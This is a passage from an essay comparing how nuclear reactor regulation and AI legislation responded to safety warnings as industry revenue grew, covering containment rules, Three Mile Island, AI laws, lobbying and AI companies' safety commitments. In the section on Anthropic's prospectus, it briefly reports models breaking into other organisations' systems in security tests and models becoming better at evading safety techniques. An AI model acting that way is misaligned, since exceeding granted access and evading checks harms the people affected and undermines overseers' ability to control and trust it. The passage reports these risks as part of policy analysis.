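American regulators then ordered better vents for Mark I plants. Their staff also wanted filters on the vents, which would trap most of the radioactive material and cost around $15 million per reactor. Beyea and von Hippel had discussed the same idea in 1982, when estimates ran from $1 million to $20 million. The commissioners declined to require filters in 2013 and dropped the subject in 2015. The measured benefits were smaller than the costs because the staff considered a meltdown very unlikely. The decision may be right for plants with limited lives ahead of them, but it came forty years after Hanauer had suggested avoiding the problem in new buildings.

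### The hearings on emergency cooling

Hendrie's phrase "particularly at this time" probably referred to a public fight over the emergency cooling systems that the containments depended on. In small-scale tests in Idaho around the start of 1971, steam had blown the emergency water out before it could reach the simulated core. The commission issued interim standards and then held hearings on them. The hearings ran from January 1972 into 1973, took up 125 days and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript.

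The main challenger was the Union of Concerned Scientists, a tiny group. Its chairman, the physicist Henry Kendall, recalled in an AIP interview (*Henry Kendall*) that its membership was at a low point during these years. It succeeded because it could cross-examine witnesses and because several of the government's own experts testified that they too had doubts.

In December 1973 the commission tightened the standards. It lowered the maximum temperature allowed for fuel cladding in a calculated accident from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit, further below the range in which cladding reacts quickly with steam and turns brittle. Some plants had to run at reduced power for a time. FAS (1975) quoted an assessment that no computer program could yet adequately describe the flow of water in a damaged reactor, but also that many reactor design engineers thought the new criteria excessively cautious.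 Later evidence supported the engineers. When researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a small working reactor from 1978, the fuel stayed cooler than they had predicted. In 1988 the regulator allowed more realistic calculations.

The warning from Kendall's group led to a binding rule, while Hanauer's, made in the same years and with the same money at stake, was shelved. Yet the group's warning now looks the more exaggerated of the two. Cost is one likely reason for the different outcomes, because an owner can meet a temperature limit by running the reactor at lower power but can't replace the building around it. Publicity is another, since Kendall's group argued its case at a hearing and Hanauer wrote to half a dozen colleagues. It's impossible to tell from these two cases which mattered more.

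### Why the orders stopped

Utilities ordered reactors faster than ever in the early 1970s and then almost stopped.

| Year | Reactors ordered in the United States | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 1967 | 31 | First peak, a year after fixed-price offers end |
| 1973 | About 40 | Oil embargo begins in October |
| 1975 | 4 | Nuclear Regulatory Commission opens in January |
| 1978 | 2 | Last orders for three decades |
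| 1979 | 0 | Three Mile Island accident in March |

The collapse came from weak demand for electricity, which affected coal and nuclear plants alike. American electricity sales rose by only about a quarter between 1973 and 1983 instead of doubling, so most of the planned expansion had no customers. High interest rates made matters worse, especially for nuclear plants, because so much of their cost falls before they sell any electricity. The accident cannot have caused the collapse, because it happened four years later. The new regulator is also a poor explanation, because utilities were already postponing and cancelling plants in 1974, before it existed, and some of those plants would have burned coal.

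Nuclear plants were also costing far more than the turnkey prices had suggested. The energy analyst Charles Komanoff calculated that the inflation-adjusted cost of building a kilowatt of nuclear capacity rose by 142% between 1971 and 1978, compared with 68% for coal.

### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Hydrogen burned inside the containment building and raised the pressure by about two atmospheres. The large, dry containment held, and very little radioactivity escaped. Beyea and von Hippel point out that some other American containments would not have withstood a fire of that size.

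Regulators took hydrogen much more seriously after this. In September 1980, when they were about to license the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee, which used Westinghouse's ice system, the advisory committee warned that the plant might need extra protection against hydrogen. The commission began to require igniters, which burn off hydrogen before much of it can collect. Hanauer had described the same weakness eight years earlier, but his warning had not led to a rule.

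The commission stopped issuing operating licences for about a year and ordered changes to control rooms, instruments, training and evacuation plans. The utilities' research magazine, EPRI Journal (1980), described two institutions that companies had set up, one to analyse safety problems and one to raise operating standards. But the industry did not spend its own money on studying better containments. According to Beyea and von Hippel, it campaigned instead to persuade people that little radioactivity would escape even if a containment failed. This suggests that owners with sunk capital may well prefer training to rebuilding, but the regulator made them pay for a good deal of new equipment.

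Utilities could bear the cost of safety rules partly because most were monopolies, and state regulators normally let them recover their costs from customers. An owner who has already invested in a plant resists a safety rule less when somebody else will pay for it. In the 1980s state regulators began to refuse to let utilities pass on some of these costs, and several utilities came close to bankruptcy.

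The Shoreham plant on Long Island shows that a warning can prevail despite a huge investment. The new rules required evacuation planning around each plant, and in 1983 the county decided that no plan could get people off the island safely. The utility finished the reactor anyway, at a cost of over $5 billion. By the time it won a federal licence in 1989, it had already agreed with the state to close the plant, which never sold power commercially. Local politicians had no share in the investment, although their voters, as the utility's customers, eventually paid for much of it.

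### Did the rules ruin the industry?

Many supporters of nuclear power argue instead that frightened regulators kept adding requirements until reactors became unaffordable, so the industry failed commercially because regulators heeded too many warnings. The physicist Bernard Cohen, a prominent advocate of nuclear power, estimated that tighter regulation had roughly quadrupled the cost of a plant by the early 1980s. New rules often applied to half-built plants, and builders had to tear out finished work while interest accumulated. If a utility has borrowed $1 billion at 10%, each year of delay adds $100 million in interest. South Korea, which built similar reactors to standard designs, reduced its costs.

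The objection explains what happened to the plants under construction in 1979 better than it explains the drop in orders, which fell because demand did. Rules were also not the only source of rising costs. In a 2020 study of containment buildings, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues linked about a third of the increase in direct costs since 1976 to safety requirements, and much of the rest to falling productivity on building sites.

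The cost of the rules also depended on their timing. The Atomic Energy Commission licensed dozens of large reactors before anyone had operated one, so its successor had to learn about their faults from existing plants. Some of the expense that critics blame on regulation came from regulating late. Hanauer and the critics might have agreed on this point, since he wanted to give companies two years' notice and apply his proposed change only to new applications.

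### Looser licensing since 2025

Forecasters now expect demand for electricity to grow quickly again, partly because of data centres, and the US government wants reactors to meet much of it. On May 23, 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14300, which requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months and sets a goal of quadrupling nuclear capacity by 2050. Congress had already asked for faster licensing in the ADVANCE Act of 2024.

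Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* describes the order as an instruction to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power. This partly restores an older arrangement, since Congress had abolished the Atomic Energy Commission largely because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The NRC's main proposal is a 553-page revision of its licensing rules. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) says the revision may be the most consequential in a generation.

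Some narrower changes are already final. In October 2026 the commission allowed companies to support their applications with test data from reactors authorised by the Energy Department or the War Department. Applicants must still meet the commission's requirements and explain how the commercial plant differs from the test reactor, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). A week later the commission set schedules for contested hearings, which had often taken years. Most hearings should now end in about a year and the simplest in six months, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026).

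Commercial success can't explain this loosening. The only large American reactors begun and finished in recent decades, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate, and started up about seven years late. The newer designs that the reforms should help have hardly any sales. Promised returns are again a motive, as they were in 1957, and so is competition with China and Russia. Supporters can also point out that American power reactors have run for decades without a release on the scale that WASH-740 assumed, and that many new designs can cool themselves without pumps. Test data from working reactors would be a better basis for a licence than the extrapolation of the 1960s, but an 18-month deadline applies whether or not the data have arrived.

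In November 2026 the commission also narrowed the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) says that the committee will concentrate on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies and emerging problems. This should save time on routine applications. But people found the faults in pressure suppression by re-examining accepted designs. When the committee raised the danger of hydrogen at Sequoyah, another plant had already been running with the same kind of ice system since 1975. Under the new rule, the committee would take up such a danger only after somebody had recognised it as an emerging issue.

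## AI laws as industry revenue grew, 2023 to 2026

Nuclear power took about twenty years to grow from a promise into an industry with billions of dollars invested in plants. Companies selling general AI models made a similar transition in about four years, and legislators were weighing warnings about their products throughout. If commercial success makes lawmakers more likely to heed warnings, binding rules should have multiplied as sales rose, whereas if it makes them less likely to, they should have rejected rules in 2026 that they would have accepted in 2023.

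### What the companies earned

OpenAI and Anthropic take most of the revenue from frontier AI, the most capable general models at a given time. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, adds up the two companies' annualized revenue. Epoch AI takes its figures mainly from press reports.

| Date | Combined annualized revenue | Growth since the previous date |
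|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | $2.1 billion | |
| Start of 2025 | $6.5 billion | 3.1 times |
| Start of 2026 | $30 billion | 4.6 times |
| August 2026 | $105 billion | 3.5 times, in under eight months |

Later reports fit the last figure. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reports $10 billion for OpenAI. At that rate, the two companies together would take in about $107 billion a year.

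Anthropic and OpenAI count some sales differently. If a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider that keeps $20, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and a $20 expense, because it regards itself as the seller. OpenAI records only the $80 it receives on certain sales of this kind. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* cites a person familiar with Anthropic's finances who said OpenAI's method would lower Anthropic's revenue by 6% to 10%. That would cut the August total by $4 billion to $6.5 billion, too little to change the trend.

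Revenue isn't profit, and OpenAI has spent far more than it earned. The OpenAI figures below come from audited documents described in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026). The Anthropic figures come from the company's share prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026).

| Company and period | Revenue | Operating loss | Loss per dollar of revenue |
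|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $3.7 billion | $8.8 billion | $2.37 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | $20.9 billion | $1.60 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $0.7 billion | $0.04 |

Headlines gave much bigger losses, such as $80.7 billion for Anthropic in those six months. Most of that was an accounting charge. Anthropic had issued notes that investors can exchange for shares. The notes gain value when the company does, and accounting rules treat that gain as a loss. Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion in cash. OpenAI remains far from profitable, and its adjusted losses widened in the third quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026).

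Forecasts for nanotechnology far exceeded its sales, but some forecasts for AI have been too low. Epoch AI noted that Anthropic had projected its revenue would grow no more than fourfold in 2026, but its annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to a reported $65 billion by the end of July. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier, and its quarterly results were nearly 20% below its own projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

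Both companies need the growth to continue because they have committed to paying for computers years ahead. Estimates of Anthropic's commitments vary with what they include. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, highlighted $441 billion, while Mowshowitz estimated total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. One equipment lease will cost about $125 billion over five years, or some $2.1 billion a month. Customers have made no matching commitment, since 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from sales that vary with use.

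These contracts should make a company resist delay much as sunk capital does, even though the money is still to be spent. If a regulator held back a new model for three months, Anthropic would owe more than $6 billion on that one lease while its customers were free to go elsewhere.

### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic went public in November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). A company that sells shares in the United States must first publish a prospectus describing the risks. Anthropic's risk section was 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 for Meta's, according to Mills' *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (2026).

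Anthropic told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that some people inside the company share this concern. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) highlights several more specific warnings. Anthropic's models do a growing share of its coding and research, including safety research, so a model with the wrong aims could corrupt the work meant to catch it. Models have also become better at evading some safety techniques, which may make their safety harder to measure. And an accident could cause more damage than the whole insurance industry could cover.

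Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. In one case a model found a password, gained administrator access and read someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no sign that the models were pursuing goals of their own. It also conceded that capabilities may advance faster than its ability to build safeguards, although its success depends on having the best models.

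Readers disagreed about how frank this was. Mills called the risk factors the wildest in the history of share offerings. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic played down the danger by mentioning extinction only briefly and treating most failures of control as ordinary business problems. Both descriptions can be accurate. Few companies warn investors about the end of humanity, but a reader of the prospectus would not guess that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%.

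In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that Anthropic wrote little about the risks to everyone other than investors, and wants a second kind of prospectus for the public. Securities law does not require one. Shareholders can sue a company for failing to disclose a danger, so lawyers tend to list every danger they can think of. A warning in a prospectus is good evidence that the company has noticed a risk, weaker evidence that its managers believe it is real, and no evidence that they will act on it.

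Investors bought the shares anyway, and the price jumped on the first day of trading. They may have thought the benefits worth the danger. But even an investor who feared extinction would have hardly any reason to avoid one company's shares, because owning something else would be no protection. Share prices are therefore weak evidence of how seriously investors take the warning.

The prospectus also shows that a company can lose customers over its safety limits. The pressure on Anthropic to drop a precaution came from the government rather than from shareholders. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with the company in August, but a divided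 appeals court upheld the label in September.

### The laws

| Date | Measure | What it requires | How it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | President Biden's executive order on AI | Developers of the largest models report their training runs and safety tests to the government | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| August 2024 | EU AI Act enters into force | Duties rise with the risk of a use; makers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious dangers | Legislators strengthened the duties on general models after ChatGPT appeared |
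| September 2024 | California's SB 1047 | Safety plans, yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down | Legislators removed a new state agency and criminal penalties; the governor vetoed the rest |
| July 2025 | Ten-year federal block on state AI laws | States stop enforcing most rules on AI | The House of Representatives passed it; the Senate struck it out by 99 votes to 1 |
| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | Large developers publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers | Asks for less than SB 1047: no audits and no shutdown duty |
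| December 2025 | New York's RAISE Act | Large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, from January 2027 | The governor negotiated lower fines and removed a ban on releasing unreasonably risky models |
| December 2025 | President Trump's order on state AI laws | The Justice Department challenges state laws in court | An order cannot itself repeal a state law |
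| July 2026 | Illinois's SB 315 | Duties similar to New York's from January 2027, and yearly independent audits from 2028 | Goes further than California or New York |
| July 2026 | EU Digital Omnibus | Postpones the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028 | Also bans apps that make fake nude images of real people |
| Pending in December 2026 | Three federal proposals | A regulator in the Commerce Department that tests frontier models and can block dangerous ones | None has passed |

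California's SB 1047 was the first serious attempt in the United States to turn warnings of AI catastrophe into law. It would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to take reasonable care to prevent mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, as did many investors and start-ups. Anthropic asked for amendments, got several, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of how they were used, and noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

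Governor Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, and by then the industry's revenue had multiplied. SB 53 had the same sponsor and addressed the same catastrophic risks, but it mostly required disclosure. Developers must publish and follow a plan for managing the worst risks, but the state does not judge whether the plan is adequate. SB 1047 would also have required audits from 2026. Illinois's SB 315 will require them two years later than that, and the law firm Morrison Foerster calls it the first state law to do so in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

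The main duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, whereas SB 1047 used training cost. A revenue threshold answers the complaint that safety rules crush small companies, but legislators could hardly have used this one in 2022, when it would have exempted even OpenAI. Apart from any effect on whether legislators believe the danger, higher revenue can therefore make a rule easier to pass because the companies it covers can afford to comply.

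As revenue grows, a fixed fine becomes a smaller share of it. The RAISE Act caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million, down from $10 million in the version that legislators first passed. At an annualized revenue of $40 billion, OpenAI earns $1 million in about 13 minutes. The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or $1.2 billion at the same revenue. A company that considered only the fines could ignore the American penalty but not the European one, though American companies also risk bad publicity and lawsuits.

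The European Commission proposed its AI law in April 2021, originally to regulate mainly narrow uses such as software that sorts job applicants. In 2022, OpenAI told officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. Near the end of negotiations, in November 2023, France, Germany and Italy asked for voluntary codes instead of binding rules for general models. France had its own AI company to consider, Mistral, which was seven months old and had sold almost nothing. The final law kept binding duties for general models, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate such models and restrict their sale.

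Europe later postponed the duties on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit. They would have applied from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The Commission argued, correctly, that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. It also presented the delay as part of a campaign to make European business more competitive. The two reasons are hard to separate, since governments that wanted the duties on time could have pushed harder for the standards.

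In Washington the main fight was over whether states could regulate AI at all. A proposed ten-year block on state regulation failed in the Senate, even though large technology companies and investors supported the idea, because governors and senators of both parties disliked taking power away from the states. The direction later changed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three proposals: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft. All three would leave stronger state laws in place and create a federal regulator that could block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also make developers get approval before they release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, the strictest of the three, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for unintended harm their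 models do to others, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of it would take 18 months to start.

### Lobbying and the 2026 elections

OpenAI spent $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024, according to its disclosures, while Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000. These sums were small for companies of their size, and OpenAI's 2024 spending was about 0.05 percent of its revenue that year. Meta, which had a large older business to protect, spent about $24 million on lobbying of all kinds in 2024.

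Companies also changed what they asked for. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most powerful models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for American leadership. OpenAI's revenue had grown enormously by then. But a new administration had also taken office, and Chinese models had come much closer to American ones, so Altman had other reasons to expect his new position to be welcome.

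Campaign money came later and in larger amounts. Super PACs are American political groups that can raise and spend without limit as long as they stay independent of candidates. They put $79 million of AI money into 68 House and Senate races in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). At the August rate, OpenAI and Anthropic together had about that much in sales every seven hours.

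Industry money went to two opposing political networks. Leading the Future supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. It started in August 2025 with about $100 million, including $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its biggest donors. Public First supports stronger safeguards, and Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to it in February 2026.

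Their largest contest was a Democratic primary in New York City in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

After that, both networks became more careful. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) analysed campaign records shortly before the November vote. It found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The analysis also found that Leading the Future had sent more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, which a watchdog group says breaks disclosure rules.

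The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive November race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. On the same day, voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

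The elections were a poor test of whether AI money affected results, however. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress and that anger over data centres helped them in some races. Most Republicans in close races lost regardless of which AI network backed them, so their party probably mattered more than their donors. Win rates are also easy to inflate. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that the cryptocurrency industry's main group claimed a win rate of about 92% by backing 74 candidates who were going to win anyway. In competitive races, 10 of its 18 candidates won.

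Political spending can also deter lawmakers it doesn't target. White argues that the cryptocurrency groups got much of their influence from lawmakers' worry about becoming the next target, and a state legislator who saw $8.1 million spent against Bores might well decide not to write an AI bill. Nobody can count the bills that went unwritten for this reason. But Bores told The Intercept that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI", and the federal proposals that followed were stricter than anything Congress had considered in 2023.

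AI wealth paid for both sides of this fight, which none of the four claims about money predicts. Anthropic's critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, have accused it of promoting fear to get rules that would hurt competitors. The company may also believe its warnings. Either way, a developer that wants to spend more on safety has a commercial reason to want a law that makes its rivals do the same. Leading the Future's best-known donors are investors and an executive whose wealth depends on the future value of AI companies, so their resistance looks more like a defence of promised returns than of past earnings.

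### Did revenue bring the rules?

At the start of 2024, no American statute dealt with catastrophic risks from frontier AI. By the end of 2026, three states had one, the EU could restrict the sale of a dangerous model, and combined revenue had grown fiftyfold. Warnings therefore led to binding rules, the fourth step, during the years of fastest growth, although the histories of nuclear power and genetically modified crops might suggest the opposite.

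The simplest explanation is that better models caused both. You and Bye suggest that revenue jumped in 2026 because AI coding programs crossed a threshold of usefulness late in 2025. A program that can work for hours without supervision is worth more to customers, and it is also easier to imagine such a program doing serious damage. Sales may have done little to persuade legislators who could see for themselves what the programs did, as ChatGPT's users had in 2022.

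AI incidents increased along with revenue. By 2026 criminals had used AI in prominent cyberattacks, and companies were admitting that their models had broken into real systems. Legislators who acted after these events may have been responding to them rather than to revenue. But such incidents can't explain SB 1047, which passed both houses in 2024 without one having prompted it.

Public concern explains the laws less well than it seems to. In the Pew surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI jumped in 2023 and then stayed flat, while nearly all of the state laws came later. However, the number of voters who care enough about AI to choose a candidate over it may have grown. Data centres probably contributed, because they brought AI and its large electricity costs close to where people live. Many of the voters who opposed them were worried about electricity costs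 rather than losing control of AI, but politicians responding to public anger do not always distinguish between these concerns.

Laws take time to pass, which makes the timing even harder to interpret. SB 53 grew out of a bill that State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, when the two companies' annualized revenue was only a little over $2 billion, and a law signed in 2025 may reflect the worries of 2023. If so, AI rules and industry revenue increased together partly by coincidence.

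Opposition to AI laws did not depend on revenue either. It was strong enough to stop California's SB 1047 in 2024, when much of it came from investors and start-ups that were protecting hoped-for profits more than existing ones. By 2026 the industry's allies had far more money but were losing more of the votes. They were more successful at weakening laws than at blocking them, as New York reduced its fines and California left out audits.

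Comparing places is more informative than comparing years, because it holds the technology fixed. California, home to the leading developers, vetoed its strictest bill and passed a milder one. Illinois, which has none of them, was the first state to require audits. This contrast and Newsom's remark about the 32 companies both fit the idea that governments regulate less when their own economies could suffer. Europe fits only in part. It had little AI revenue, with Mistral still below $1 billion a year according to You and Bye, and it passed the broadest law, but it then delayed part of that law in the hope of building an AI industry. New York, where finance and technology companies are important, fell somewhere between California and Illinois. Four places are too few to prove anything, and they differ in their politics as well as their industries.

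In a single amendment, the Digital Omnibus, European legislators postponed one set of AI rules and added another. The postponed rules would have cost banks, employers and manufacturers money. The new rule bans apps that make fake nude images, and hardly any respectable company sells such apps. The profits at stake would explain the difference, but so would the victims. People shown in fake nude images are identifiable and have obvious injuries, while someone wrongly rejected by a hiring program may never find out.

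A fair test would need a record of every serious bill, including those that never left committee, scored by how much each would have made developers change. It would compare legislatures that heard the same warning in the same year but had different amounts of revenue at stake, and AI uses that are about equally dangerous but not equally profitable. It would also have to cover more than three years, because several of these rules have not yet taken effect. Illinois's first audits are due in 2028. Europe passed some duties while the industry was small and postponed them as their start dates approached.

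## What became of the safety promises AI companies made before they had much revenue

AI developers made their own safety promises years before these laws, mostly when they had little or nothing to sell. Those promises are a direct test of whether norms set before a company has revenue last once it does.

| Promise | Revenue at the time | Original wording | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
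| Asilomar AI Principles, January 2017 | OpenAI had none; Google paid for DeepMind | "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards" | Never tested |
| OpenAI's Charter, April 2018 | None | "stop competing with and start assisting" a safer rival | Never tested |
| Staged release of GPT-2, 2019 | Almost none | "we are not releasing the trained model" | Kept |
| OpenAI's nonprofit control, 2015 | None | "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" | Weakened |
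| OpenAI's profit cap, March 2019 | Almost none | Returns "capped at 100x their investment" | Dropped in 2025 |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, September 2023 | About $100 million a year by the end of 2023 | "temporarily pause training" if safety falls behind | Safeguards kept; duty to pause weakened in 2026 |

### Promises too vague to break

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers to Asilomar, where the biologists had met in 1975. They agreed on 23 principles, whose signatories included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI. One principle called for AI teams to avoid cutting corners on safety, but the signatories did not define corner-cutting or appoint anyone to look for it. No funder had the kind of power over DeepMind's owner, Google, that the NIH had over the biologists.

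In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute quoted the Asilomar AI Principles in an open letter and complained that AI laboratories were not planning with the care the principles called for. Sam Altman answered that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. The principles included no way to settle the disagreement.

OpenAI's Charter made a more specific promise to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. The Charter defined artificial general intelligence as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. But OpenAI itself would judge the rival's values and chances, and an outsider could hardly prove that the right estimate was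 55% rather than 45%.

OpenAI has never used the Charter's clause on helping a rival. It came closest in November 2023, when the directors who had just dismissed Altman discussed a merger with Anthropic, but the talks went nowhere and had little to do with the conditions that trigger the clause. Altman has since argued that OpenAI's early arrangements suited a world in which one project might dominate, not one with many strong companies. That is a fair point about the Charter too, since helping one of several rivals would not end the race. Critics answer that OpenAI did much to start the race by releasing ChatGPT.

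### GPT-2: a precaution that suited the business

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue a passage of text for several paragraphs. The company published only a small version, fearing that people would use the full one to mass-produce spam and fake news. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. By then it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and a survey by Cornell researchers had found that readers rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than the next-largest version's.

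OpenAI therefore kept its promise. It ended the precaution because the evidence was reassuring, the same reason the NIH gave for relaxing its rules. Some researchers had called the precaution a publicity stunt. It also gained little time, because two young researchers recreated the full model that August for about $50,000 worth of computing.

When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the model on its own computers and sold access to it. It said that sales would pay for research and that it could cut off anyone who misused the model. Both reasons are plausible, but a company that wants to sell access to a model also has a commercial reason not to give it away. This form of caution required no commercial sacrifice from OpenAI, so its survival is weak evidence of a strong safety norm.

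### OpenAI's nonprofit and the profit cap

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. By 2019 it needed more money than donors would give, so it created a company under the nonprofit's control and limited what investors could earn. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and any returns above the investors' limits would go to the nonprofit.

The nonprofit's control of OpenAI was most seriously tested in November 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid". More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft. Many of them were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Altman was back within five days. A law firm later concluded that concerns about product safety had not caused the dismissal, so money did not override a safety warning in this case.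 But the episode did show that the directors could not enforce their most important power, which was to remove the chief executive.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed ending the nonprofit's control. Former employees and outside academics objected in an open letter, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who enforce charity law in those states, began questioning OpenAI about it. In May 2025 OpenAI dropped that part of its restructuring plan. Under the arrangement completed that October, the nonprofit owns about 26% of the company and appoints its directors, whom it can also remove. The nonprofit's safety committee can stop a release.

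OpenAI removed its profit cap. It said it needed to raise money on ordinary terms, and SoftBank, a Japanese investor, had reserved the right to cut billions of dollars from its investment if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. Critics said that profits OpenAI had once pledged to the public would now go to shareholders. The nonprofit's stake was worth about $130 billion at the company's $500 billion valuation, but nobody can say whether that fairly compensated the public for losing an unlimited claim on profits above the cap.

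Revenue had little direct part in this change. OpenAI's losses still exceeded its revenue, so it needed outside money, and it dropped the cap on investors' returns so that it could promise them more.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was built on if-then commitments. If a model could do certain dangerous things, such as help people with basic training make biological weapons, the company had to have stronger safeguards in place. Anthropic called these sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company originally wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models outran its safety procedures.

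One if-then commitment came due, and Anthropic met it. In May 2025 it activated the third level of safeguards for relevant models, though it was unsure whether they had crossed the threshold. It built classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers, to block help with weapons. Anthropic (2026) called the cost reasonable when explaining the policy's third version. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the original policy.

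Anthropic loosened some details of its promises. In October 2024 it admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval led to rushed work. In the same month that it activated the third level, it narrowed the security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders, arguing that the few employees able to steal a model hardly affected the dangers in question.

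Anthropic made a large change to its safety commitments on February 24, 2026, when its annualized revenue was about $14 billion, some 140 times the figure at the end of 2023. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes the duty to hold back a highly capable model depend on the competition.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises if it cannot show that catastrophic risk is contained |
|---|---|
| No competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until it can show this, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
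| Every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures | Delay until it matches them |
| A close competitor lacks strong safety measures | No promise to delay |

People who worry about a race are mostly thinking of the third situation. The second will also be rare, because Anthropic needs strong evidence about every competitor. If it has five competitors and is 90% confident in each one's safety measures, it can be only 59% confident in all five (0.9⁵), assuming these judgments are independent. The promise therefore gets weaker as more companies reach the frontier.

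Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. If a careful company stopped alone, it argued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Its tests could no longer show that the biological risk was low, but they couldn't show that it was high either, which made it hard to persuade others to act. Governments had moved slowly and were prioritizing competitiveness. Some of the protection Anthropic had planned for later models was also beyond any single company, it said, citing a RAND report that called security against the most capable spy agencies "currently not possible".

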